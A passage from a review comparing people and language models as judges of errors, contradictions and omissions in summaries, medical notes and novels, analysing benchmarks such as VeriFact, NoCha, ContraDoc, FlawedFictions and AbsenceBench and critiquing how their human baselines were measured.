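These models date from 2024, but researchers still use MEDEC. *Medmarks* (2026) includes it in a large suite of medical benchmarks, and *MedGuards* (2026) uses it to test a group of models that work together to find and correct errors.

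People outperformed models by a much wider margin on an earlier benchmark. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a set of 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The team designed three tasks that often cause errors but leave little room for argument about what counts as one: writing a maths problem to a list of requirements, checking each part of a claim against supplied evidence, and deciding whether a question can be answered or rests on a false premise. About 62% of GPT-4's responses and 80% of Llama 2's contained errors.

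Kamoi and colleagues then tested whether twelve language models could detect those errors. Even GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus caught very few, and all twelve models did much worse than people. Asking a model several times, or combining several models, didn't help. The models' explanations were also unreliable, and open models often gave faulty reasons for correct verdicts.

Only the second task, which covers 300 of the 900 responses, involves checking a text against a source, and even there the judge has to assess another model's reasoning about the evidence. For example, a response might reach the right conclusion but skip part of the claim. ReaLMistake is therefore better evidence about finding flaws in reasoning than about finding a wrong detail in a summary. The result is also from early 2024, and models have become far better at reasoning since then, so people may no longer have the same lead.

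### Agreement with other readers

Several other studies lack an independent answer key. They measure how closely a model agrees with people and compare that with how closely people agree with one another.

In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied short "highlights" that a model wrote from hotel descriptions for the travel site trivago. They hired 124 crowd workers to mark errors in 496 highlights and assigned two workers to each highlight. The workers looked for claims that contradicted the description, took something out of context or had no basis in it. GPT-4o marked errors in the same highlights. The overlap scores below are F1 scores, where 1 means that two sets of marks match completely. The stricter count also requires the marks to give the same type of error.

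| Whose marks | Longer descriptions | Shorter descriptions | Longer, same error type | Shorter, same error type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second workers | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o and first workers | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o and second workers | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Schmidtová and colleagues' finding that no model reached the human level holds for the longer descriptions, but not clearly for the shorter ones. On those, GPT-4o overlapped with the workers about as much as they did with each other, and on the stricter count it matched the first set of workers better than the second set did. This was partly because GPT-4o marked more passages, which increases overlap by chance. It marked 298 in the highlights of shorter descriptions, while the two sets of workers marked 144 and 161.

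The human marks are a poor standard. Each worker also received two highlights with glaring errors as attention checks, such as a hotel in Dubai with views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed, despite a bonus for doing so. Two of the other models in the study, o3-mini and Gemma3, passed. When experts at the company reviewed 60 of the workers' marks, they found no real error in 32.

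False alarms were more common with longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a detail in the text marked it as an error. If so, two workers would tend to mark the same hard-to-find details, and some of their higher agreement on longer texts would come from shared mistakes. A model that found those details would be penalized for correctly leaving them unmarked. GPT-4o's marks were often wrong too, sometimes with nonsensical reasons, so the study doesn't show that it was better than the workers, only that agreement with them is a poor measure of accuracy.

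In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B summarize the hospital stays of 100 intensive-care patients from their records. They split these summaries, and the ones doctors had originally written, into 13,290 statements, some of them whole sentences and others single claims extracted by a model. Three clinicians from a group of 25 checked each statement against the patient's notes and labeled it supported, not supported or not addressed. The majority label became the reference, and additional clinicians settled the 478 cases in which all three differed.

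One summary correctly stated that a patient with a severe infection was put on a breathing machine, but it gave the wrong reason. It attributed this to worsening septic shock, while the nursing notes recorded that it was for a procedure.

VeriFact, the automatic system, searches the notes for up to 50 relevant facts and gives them to Llama 3.1 70B, which judges the statement. The abstract compares its best agreement with the reference labels, 92.7%, with the highest agreement between clinicians, 88.5%, and suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician. But the first number is for sentences and the second is for single claims. They also measure different things. When two clinicians outvote a third, only one of the three disagrees with the final label, but two of the three possible *pairs* disagree. Disagreement between pairs is therefore about twice as common as disagreement with the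 majority. Halving it gives a rough estimate of how often each clinician matched the majority:

| Statements from model-written summaries | Two clinicians agree | Clinician agrees with majority (estimate) | VeriFact agrees with reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | About 94% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | About 92% | 92.7% |

The estimate favors the clinicians, because each clinician's own vote counts toward the majority. Comparing VeriFact with the agreement between pairs of clinicians favors VeriFact, because a group's label is less noisy than one person's. A fair comparison would fall somewhere between the two, so the data support the claim that VeriFact roughly matched a clinician, but not that it was better.

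Most statements in the model-written summaries were supported, and the clinicians mostly agreed on those. Agreement fell to between 31% and 34% among statements that at least one clinician had called "not supported". It would have been 33% if every such statement had split the three clinicians two to one, so all three rarely agreed that a statement was unsupported. The reference labels are therefore least certain where a judge has to detect an error. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) provides the final 13,070 statements with every clinician's label and the verdicts of several newer open models, so other researchers can now examine those cases directly.

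*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) asked judges a narrower question, whether a summary contained specific facts. For each of 30 patients, senior physicians picked three facts that any good summary of the stay should contain, such as a new diagnosis or a follow-up appointment, which made 90 facts in total. Two AI systems each summarised all 30 stays. Seven physicians checked whether each fact was present, and their majority answer was the reference. A jury of ten language models also voted on whether each fact was present.

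| Summaries written with | Jury against seven physicians (kappa) | Jury's lead over a single physician | 95% confidence interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.15 | −0.01 to 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.75 | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.15 |

Grolleau and colleagues scored each physician against the other six, which avoids counting a physician's own vote. They conclude only that the jury was not meaningfully worse than one physician, and the results support that. The jury's larger lead appears in the abstract, but its lead was almost zero on the second set of summaries, and both intervals include zero.

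The comparison also favours the jury because it compares ten models with one person. Voting removes random mistakes, and the jury agreed with the physicians much better than any of its members did alone. A panel of physicians would have the same advantage over a single physician. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer research summaries, compared model panels with expert panels. Individual experts agreed only modestly on whether a claim was faithful (0.36 to 0.43), while a panel of five models reached a kappa of up to 0.67 with the experts as a group. The 0.67 came from the best of several voting rules, so it is probably a little optimistic.

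MedFactEval mainly tests for omissions. A judge is given a fact and only has to check whether a short summary includes it, without reading the patient's notes. The jury also looked for statements that contradicted the key facts, and it caught at least one subtle case, in which a summary said a patient had started a blood thinner when the patient had switched from another one. But Grolleau and colleagues compared the jury with physicians only on whether facts were present, not on finding contradictions.

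### Why people lead in some studies and models in others

Specialist knowledge explains part of the difference. An untrained reader can check whether a support agent promised a refund, but finding a wrong treatment in a MEDEC note takes medical training. The models of 2024 had somewhat less medical knowledge than the doctors. Expertise doesn't make people thorough, however. The FaithBench specialists knew what a hallucination was but still missed many until a colleague pointed them out.

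Time matters at least as much. The VeriFact clinicians spent 1,618 hours on their first round of labels, or nearly two and a half minutes per label, often searching through long records for a single detail. ReaLMistake's experts took about six minutes per response. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a study in which physicians took about ten minutes to rate a summary of patient records, while o3-mini took 22 seconds. When the source is long and the pay is low, as in the hotel study, people have good reason to stop searching early.

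Models also have trouble searching. When VeriFact retrieved five facts for each sentence in the model-written summaries, its chance-corrected agreement with the clinicians was between 0.54 and 0.69, depending on the search settings. With fifty facts, it was between 0.87 and 0.92. The same model made the judgements each time, so the search's failure to retrieve the relevant note caused many of the model's apparent errors of judgement.

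The choice of errors can also determine how models compare with people. FaithBench keeps the cases on which detectors disagree, and ReaLMistake uses tasks chosen because strong models get them wrong but people can manage them. Both choices lower the models' scores. MedFactEval makes the task easier for models by having them check whether a summary mentions a given fact instead of finding what is wrong with it.

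Finally, the result depends on whether a study measures agreement with annotators or correctness. GPT-4o looked worse than people in much of the hotel study, which used crowd workers' answers as the reference, and better than people in the Airbnb study, which used an auditor's. If Wu and colleagues had instead used their annotators' majority answer, at least six of the 16 untruthful notes that GPT-4o correctly flagged would have counted as false alarms, and the annotators would have scored 100%.

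## Contradictions in stories and long documents

Many of VeriFact's mistakes came from a search that missed the relevant note. In a story, finding one relevant passage may not be enough, because a claim can depend on several passages that are far apart. For example, one claim about the novel *How to Solve Your Own Murder* is that the character Emily Sparrow was pregnant with John's child. The chapters set in 1966 leave two possible fathers. Later chapters reveal that Emily's baby grew up and had a daughter, Annie, and later still John tells Annie that he is her grandfather. A judge has to combine these facts to see that the claim is true. Gemini 1.5 Pro was given the whole novel but rejected the claim because the book never explicitly names the father.

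### Pairs of claims about new novels

The claim about Emily comes from NoCha, a benchmark introduced in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024). People who read novels for pleasure wrote its 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books. All but four of the books came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models had probably not seen them, or summaries of them, in training. The books average almost 100,000 words.

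Each pair contains a true claim and a false one about the same event or character. One example on NoCha's website comes from the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the key is actually a cure for a poison.

The model receives the whole book and one claim from a pair, explains its reasoning, and answers true or false. It then does the same for the other claim and gets credit only if both answers are right. Random guessing would get credit for about a quarter of pairs, and always answering true would get credit for none.

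| Judge | True claims right | False claims right | Average | Both claims right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Calls everything true | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 75.9% | 76.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2% | 64.7% | 73.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.7% | 83.7% | 71.7% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3% | 83.5% | 69.4% | 41.0% |

The models' scores cover somewhat different sets of books, because some books were too long for some models and the Gemini models refused to process others. All the open models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing.

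Pair scoring also exposes verdicts that are right by luck. GPT-4o got at least one claim right in 602 of its 617 pairs, so in nearly all of its 273 failures it gave the true and the false claim the same answer, evidently because it had not found the detail that separates them. Three of the researchers checked explanations for books they had read and found errors even when the verdict was correct, in 22% of GPT-4o's explanations and 17% of Claude 3 Opus's.

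To check the labels, Karpinska and colleagues hired a new annotator for each of six books, choosing people who had already read them. These readers agreed with 148 of 152 labels on single claims, or 97.4%. The comparable figure for GPT-4o is its 76.7% average, about 21 points lower. Comparing the human figure with GPT-4o's headline score of 55.8%, which requires both claims in a pair to be right, would double the gap. If the 152 claims formed 76 complete pairs, the readers got both claims right for 94.7% to 97.4% of the pairs, still far ahead of every model.

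*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reported that, as of February 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview led the NoCha leaderboard, judging both claims correctly in 67.4% of pairs. Even if it got one claim right in every pair it failed, its accuracy on single claims would be 83.7%, well below the readers' 97.4%. Pham and colleagues also trained small models on thousands of machine-written claims about older books, but this raised the NoCha score of Llama 3.1 8B from 16.5% to only 32.2%.

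Models have improved a great deal since o1-preview, and a different test suggests that the gap on NoCha may have narrowed. Fiction.liveBench tests models with questions about stories from a writing website, which Epoch AI says require inferring what characters believe and the order of events. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark*, o3 answered every question correctly when given about 96,000 words of text, roughly the length of an average NoCha novel. However, the test has only 36 questions, and answering a question is a different task from noticing that a plausible claim is slightly wrong.

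### Three groups of people, three sets of errors

NoCha's readers knew which claim to check. People are much worse at checking a summary, where they first have to find the error, even when the story is short.

Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, collected 32 amateur stories from Reddit, averaging under 800 words, and had language models write three summaries of each. They first tried out annotators from two websites. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk passed 97% of the 96 summaries and freelancers from Upwork passed 64%, while the researchers themselves passed 45%. The team dropped Mechanical Turk and then compared three ways of checking the summaries:

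- **Sentence by sentence.** Three Upwork annotators labelled every sentence and explained each objection. A summary failed if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
- **Experts.** Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a shared verdict. All three had initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries.
- **With suggestions.** GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary. Three new Upwork annotators responded to each suggestion before giving a verdict.

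The experts found errors in 19 summaries that the sentence-by-sentence annotators had passed, and missed errors in 11 that those annotators had failed. The annotators had nonetheless agreed almost perfectly with one another (a kappa of 0.85), which normally suggests that labels are reliable.

In the final labels, Subbiah and colleagues counted a summary as unfaithful if either the sentence-by-sentence annotators or the experts had rejected it. The third group had seen GPT-4's suggestions, which sometimes persuaded people to reject accurate statements, so the researchers reviewed that group's objections by hand before accepting any. The number of unfaithful summaries rose from 35 to 60. Of these, the sentence-by-sentence annotators alone caught two, the experts alone caught four, and the third group alone caught six.

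Most of the errors that a group missed were small. Only the sentence-by-sentence annotators objected to a summary that used a mix of pronouns for a male narrator. Only the experts noticed that it was a mistake to describe a dog as "named Tomorrow". The dog believes this is its name because a girl keeps telling it "I'll see you tomorrow", but the reader is meant to realize that the dog is wrong. Only the group with suggestions caught a summary in which one man both rejects and insults a woman. In the story, one man rejects her and his husband insults her.

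The final labels can be used to score the groups alongside the models. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Judge | Unfaithful summaries flagged, of 60 | Faithful summaries flagged, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators, sentence by sentence | 35 | 0 |
| Experts | 43 | 0 |
| Annotators with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 |
| GPT-4, checking a list of claims | 35 | 10 |
| GPT-4, yes or no | 21 | 7 |
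| GPT-4, brief reasoning first | 5 | 1 |
| Claude 3, yes or no | 5 | 0 |

The first two groups of people have zero false alarms only because any summary that either group rejected was counted as unfaithful. In the best model method, ChatGPT split each summary into claims and GPT-4 checked them one at a time. This method found as many unfaithful summaries as the sentence-by-sentence annotators did, but its ten false alarms lowered its balanced accuracy to 65%, compared with their 79%.

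Scoring the experts against the sentence-by-sentence labels alone removes that advantage. Their balanced accuracy is then 68.7%, barely above the 67.1% for GPT-4 with a list of claims. But those labels leave out real errors. Of GPT-4's 21 apparent false alarms, 11 were on summaries marked unfaithful in the final labels.

People and GPT-4 also missed different errors. In 14 summaries, all three sentence-by-sentence annotators had rejected the same sentence, so the error was presumably obvious to a human reader. The experts caught 13 of these errors and GPT-4 caught 10. In the 21 summaries where one annotator had missed the error, GPT-4 caught 14 and the experts caught 11. The samples are too small to establish a pattern, but based on these results, a model may be most useful as a second reader.

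The final labels probably still miss some errors. The sentence-by-sentence annotators caught 24 of the 43 summaries that the experts rejected, or 56%. If they caught the same share of all unfaithful summaries, there would be about 63 in total. The real number is probably higher, since the same errors tend to be hard for both groups.

### Texts that contradict themselves

Two other benchmarks test people and models on texts that contradict themselves. There is no separate source to check against, so both have to compare every part of the text with every other part. Neither is told which sentence might be inconsistent with the rest.

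To build *ContraDoc*, Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023) had GPT-4 write statements that contradict something in a news article, Wikipedia page or story. A program then added each statement to the document or replaced the original statement with it. Annotators who saw the two sentences highlighted confirmed that they conflicted. The benchmark has 449 documents with a contradiction and 442 without, none much longer than 1,600 words.

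For the human baseline, different people read 150 of these documents without highlighting, one person per document. They and GPT-4 had to decide whether each document contradicted itself and, if so, quote the evidence. People flagged 27 of the 75 flawed documents and quoted the right sentence for 20. GPT-4 flagged 30 and quoted the right sentence for 26. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can outperform people at this task, but a difference of six documents could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger that both missed most of the contradictions. As with SummEdits, contradictions that annotators can easily confirm once marked are hard to find in unmarked text.

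How the task was posed affected detection more than whether GPT-4 or a person did it. Over the full benchmark, GPT-4 flagged 8% of the flawed documents when it had to answer only yes or no, and 39% when it also had to quote evidence. When it was told that a document contained a contradiction and had to list the five most suspicious sentences, the list included the right one 70% of the time. GPT-4 could therefore often locate a contradiction that it would not report without being told there was one.

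The FlawedFictions benchmark uses plot holes instead. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, describe how they make one:

1. A model divides an old short story into three acts and lists facts from the first, such as a character's habits or the season.
2. It picks a fact that matters moderately to the plot. Reversing a trivial fact might change nothing, and reversing a central one could turn the story into nonsense.
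3. A model rewrites the story as if that fact were false.
4. A program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. At least three annotators look at the proposed plot hole, and it stays only if most of them accept it.

In one story, Old Man Eckert never speaks of his own affairs. After he disappears, the neighbours trade theories "colored by the personal stories Eckert had shared over the years". No sentence directly negates another, so the reader has to infer that a man who never talks about himself can't have shared personal stories.

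The benchmark pairs 207 such stories with 207 unaltered ones, averaging about 730 words. Nine English students were given the same instructions as the models and read 50 of the stories, with three students per story. They earned a bonus for high accuracy.

| Benchmark | Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraDoc, 150 documents | People | 36% | 13% | 61% |
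| ContraDoc, 150 documents | GPT-4 | 40% | 9% | 65% |
| FlawedFictions, 50 stories | People | 64% | 12% | 76% |
| FlawedFictions, all stories | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 31% | 76% |
| FlawedFictions, all stories | o1, low effort | 44% | 3% | 71% |
| FlawedFictions, all stories | GPT-4o, step by step | 45% | 17% | 64% |

(The false-alarm rates for FlawedFictions follow from the published precision and recall.)

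Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same accuracy as the students but made different mistakes. The students overlooked details, which Ahuja and colleagues attribute to the limits of working memory. The models more often misinterpreted details, flagging a character's bluff as a contradiction or magic in a fairy tale as an error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrongly flagged a plot hole where a character who "will not try any suit more than once" tries on several suits.

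A few of these apparent false alarms were correct, since an unaltered story can have a plot hole of its own. Annotators checked 37 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's objections to original stories and accepted eight. Ahuja and colleagues left those stories out of the final scores.

Later results on both benchmarks are sparse. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, sampled repeatedly, correctly flagged 79% of ContraDoc's flawed documents and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 74.5%. This is well above the 61% for people in 2023, but the documents and prompt were different. For FlawedFictions, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) cites o3-mini's 63% as an example of how poorly even large commercial models do, but omits Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 76%.

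### Length, inference or knowing the book

People did far better than the models on NoCha but about as well as the best models on ContraDoc and FlawedFictions. The obvious explanations for the large gap on NoCha are that the books are long, checking the claims requires inference, and the human readers already knew the books.

The best evidence on length comes from four short-story collections in NoCha. Karpinska and colleagues gave models the same claims twice, once with only the relevant story and once with the whole collection, so any drop in performance must come from the extra text. Among these 2024 models, Claude 3 Opus lost as much as 44.5 points, GPT-4o lost less, and the Gemini models were hardly affected. The models also made many mistakes when given only the relevant story, so length can't be the only cause of their errors.

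In FlawedFictions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 76% on the shorter stories to 56% on a set of longer ones averaging 2,700 words. It still flagged 77% of the flawed stories, but its false-alarm rate doubled to about 64%. A longer story gives a judge more chances to object to something harmless. But the longer stories are also all fairy tales and come from a different collection, so length isn't the only difference. No students read them, so we don't know whether people would have done better. On ContraDoc, where all the documents are short, GPT-4 did no worse on the longer ones.

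Karpinska and colleagues had annotators sort 121 of the NoCha pairs by how much of the book a reader needs to settle them. The commercial models got 59.8% of pairs right when one or two sentences were enough, though there were only 15 such pairs. They got 47.6% right when a longer passage was needed and 41.6% when the whole book was needed. In a further test, GPT-4o received only the 50 excerpts that a keyword search ranked highest, about a sixth of each book. It got 73.3% of the one-or-two-sentence pairs right but only 41.4% of those that needed the whole book. Shortening the text didn't remove the difficulty of combining passages, though the search may also have missed some relevant ones.

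*NovelHopQA* (2025) varies both length and inference, using novel excerpts of roughly 48,000 to 96,000 words and questions that take one to four steps of reasoning. Doubling the length lowered most models' scores on one-step questions by four to six points, while going from one step to four typically lowered scores by 14 to 17. These results show that length and inference each cause errors of their own. They don't prove that inference matters more in general, because doubling the text and quadrupling the steps aren't equivalent changes.

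The distance between contradictory statements seems to matter less than the kind of contradiction. In ContraDoc, GPT-4 located 89% of contradictions between statements more than four sentences apart, but only 51% of those within a single sentence. Li and colleagues think the kind of contradiction explains this difference. GPT-4 found 88% of contradictions involving numbers but 50% of those involving a character's emotions, and the kinds were not evenly spread across distances.

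These tests help explain why models fail on long stories, but they can't show how much of the gap between models and people comes from length or inference, because no human readers took them under varied conditions.

None of the designs varies how well the reader knows the book, though this probably matters. NoCha's annotators had finished the novel before they saw a claim, so they already knew who Annie's grandfather was, whereas the model had to work it out while answering. The claim writers also chose events they remembered, which other readers are likely to remember too.

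On the other three benchmarks, people read unfamiliar texts and missed between 17% and 64% of the flawed ones. That fits the idea that knowing the book gave NoCha's readers much of their lead, but people on the other benchmarks also had to search for an unknown error, while NoCha's readers had a specific claim to check. To separate the effect of familiarity from that of the task, researchers would need to give NoCha's claims to people who had never read the novels, along with the text and enough time to read it.

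## Missing facts

In most of the tests so far, the error was in the text, even if a judge had to read a whole novel to recognise it. When a text omits a fact, as the bridge summary does with the missing repair money, every sentence can still be correct, so the judge has to work out from the source what should be there.

A judge can miss an omission because it overlooks a fact in the source, decides that the fact doesn't matter, or wrongly assumes that the summary mentions it. Studies of omissions differ in how many of these judgments the judge has to make. In MedFactEval, physicians had already chosen the facts, so the judges only had to look for them in the summary.

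### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) also didn't require models to judge what was important. Each model received a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. A short program that compares two files could do this task perfectly.

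The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 73.5% | 91.4% | 35.7% | 66.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with each gap marked | 87.4% | 97.7% | 64.9% | 83.3% |

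All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the differences between conditions are now more informative than the scores themselves.

When the researchers inserted lines instead of deleting them, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. The large gap between additions and omissions may partly reflect the choice of inserted lines, which came from Harry Potter and would stand out in a poem or program even to a reader who had never seen the original. A line from another poem by the same poet would have made a fairer comparison.

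The last row of the table is better evidence. For that test, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude still had to work out which line belonged there, but it no longer had to find the gap, and its average score rose by 16 points. Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deletions because of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each part of its input to the other parts, since a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. The result fits that explanation, but a marker would make the task easier for any reader. No people took the test, so it can't show that the weakness is specific to models.

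Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can copy out a long missing stretch all at once, while scattered single gaps keep interrupting it. If that is right, one fact missing from an otherwise complete summary would be particularly hard to detect.

### Answer keys with missing answers

Models show a similar imbalance when they review answer keys. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in lists of acceptable answers, either adding a wrong answer or leaving out a right one. Models detected the wrong answers six to seven times as often as the missing ones. After adjustment for false alarms on correct keys, the models scored 0.30 for wrong answers and 0.09 for missing ones, which was not clearly above zero.

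One proposed explanation is that a reviewer can check each listed answer in turn, but has to produce the list again to find a missing one. Models are worse at producing lists than at checking individual answers. In one test, models from the Qwen2.5 family received a list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". When they judged one word at a time, their F1 scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.77, with larger models doing better. When they had to list every word that fitted the rule, their scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.48. The models understood the rules, since they scored 0.99 when writing them as working programs.

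These models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, the gap between its judging and listing scores shrank from 0.26 to 0.01. But that task had a simple rule for what belongs on the list, and no such rule determines which facts belong in a summary.

### Removing one fact from a clinical note

Fox and colleagues tested whether judges notice omissions when they also have to decide what matters. They work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they recommend their own method. They have released the notes, prompts and verdicts, so other researchers can check the results.

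Their sources are transcripts of medical consultations. Some are conversations between clinicians and actors or other simulated visits, and the team wrote the rest. They made each test item as follows:

1. A model reads the transcript and lists the facts that a complete note should contain. Three further model calls check the list. On consultations the team had written, this step recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the team's own lists.
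2. Models compare a note with the transcript and the list, and repair it. This was necessary because all 98 of the clinicians' notes that the team audited had at least one significant discrepancy with the transcript.
3. A model finds every place where the repaired note states a particular fact, and the fact's main statement is deleted. Some versions also lose every other mention, while others keep a fragment or a full restatement.
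4. Models from two different families check the result. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely passed, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally.

The main test set has 293 notes with an omission, 202 with added or altered content, and 112 repaired notes. Each flawed note is paired with its repaired version.

Models did nearly all of this work. A physician on the team checked samples, but no independent clinician has confirmed that a doctor would expect the note to include the missing facts. The standard is also stricter than ordinary practice, since a good short note may leave some facts out.

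The main measure compares a judge's scores for the two notes in a pair. The judge reads the transcript with one note at a time. It gets a full point if it scores the flawed note lower and half a point for a tie, so a judge that gives every note the same score gets 0.5, the same as chance.

Fox and colleagues tried eight judge designs, all using the same GPT model with reasoning switched off. The designs varied in what the judge had to check, how it answered and how many times it was asked.

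| Checks for | Answer | Times asked | Paired score: added or altered content | Paired score: omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Repaired notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
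| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Faithfulness and completeness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Faithfulness and completeness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The first four judge designs had instructions to check only faithfulness, and a note with a missing fact is still faithful, so they should score near 0.5 on omissions. The other four are the fair test, and they scored 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions, which is very low compared with their 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content. The published summary combines both groups and reports 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions and 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content.

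Most of the shortfall came from ties. The completeness judge that gave a single score from 0 to 10 scored both notes the same in 63% of the omission pairs. It scored the flawed note lower in 27% and higher in 10%, so when the scores differed, the order was usually correct.

In some of the ties, the judge may have noticed that a minor detail was missing and still considered the note good enough. The best design scored higher on critical facts (0.683) than on peripheral ones (0.568), as this would predict. Even so, 0.683 is a poor result for facts that two models had independently graded as critical.

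Clearer instructions helped only a little. The prompt for Composo's own commercial judge included a line stating that omissions are not errors, and deleting it didn't improve detection. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. Fox and colleagues also tried an optimiser, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better, but its gains disappeared on consultations that weren't used to tune the prompt.

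### Listing the facts and then checking each one

The judges did better when the researchers replaced the question "is anything missing?" with a series of questions about particular facts. The full procedure has five steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes duplicates and unsupported items, then grades each remaining fact by importance.
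3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. A model takes a second look at the facts marked absent.
5. A program flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

For the bridge story, the list would include "the council has not yet found the money for repairs". The judge could then check for that statement and report if it was missing.

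This procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the repaired notes. It caught 39.7% of the omissions graded as critical in the benchmark.

The last step, combining the verdicts on individual facts, strongly affects how many omissions a system catches. Many systems average the verdicts into one coverage score, but one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. On a smaller set of notes held back for testing, average coverage was 95.3% for repaired notes and 92.9% for those with omissions. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions. Flagging a note whenever any critical fact was judged absent caught 20.6%, with the same verdicts and false-alarm rate.

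The second method puts the whole procedure into one prompt. One of the optimiser's prompts contained instructions to list the transcript's facts and then check them, but the judge couldn't follow them because it originally wasn't given space to reason. With a large reasoning budget, the judge gave nearly all repaired notes a perfect 10. The researchers then flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

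| Judge | Notes with omissions flagged | Repaired notes flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 51% |
| Separate steps for listing and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% | 61% |
| One prompt, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 65% |

The single prompt caught more omissions than the five-step procedure and cost about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents. But it gives only a score, while the five-step procedure identifies the missing fact. Both are clear improvements, but each missed most of the notes with omissions. The researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, although the rules held up reasonably well on further notes.

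The evaluation may be circular because the five-step procedure closely resembles the way the team built the test and uses the same model to list the facts. A simpler fact-checking method with different prompts and a different model for the list reached a similar paired score on the held-out notes (0.80, against 0.79 for a shorter version of the team's procedure), which suggests that the shared model isn't the main reason for the gain. The team's physician also reviewed ten notes on which the procedure and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which judgment came from which, and agreed with the procedure every time. This is encouraging, but the physician is an author and ten notes is a small sample.

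The coverage score from the five-step procedure is a weaker test of faithfulness. It reached only 0.661 on added or altered content, well below all eight ordinary designs. A note can contain every expected fact and also an invented symptom, so a judge that checks only for expected facts can pass it. A developer using this method would need another judge to check whether the note's contents are accurate. The single prompt avoided this problem and scored 0.978.

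### More reasoning and a different model

The eight designs did not allow for reasoning, so their results are a poor guide to how a current model would perform with reasoning on. Fox and colleagues reran several prompts on the held-out notes with a large reasoning budget.

| Judge | Paired score on omissions, no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary completeness prompt | 0.570 | 0.670 |
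| The same prompt, with the list of facts supplied | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Detailed hand-written omission prompt | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Optimised prompt that lists facts first | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Separate verdict on each fact (shorter version) | 0.786 | Not tested |

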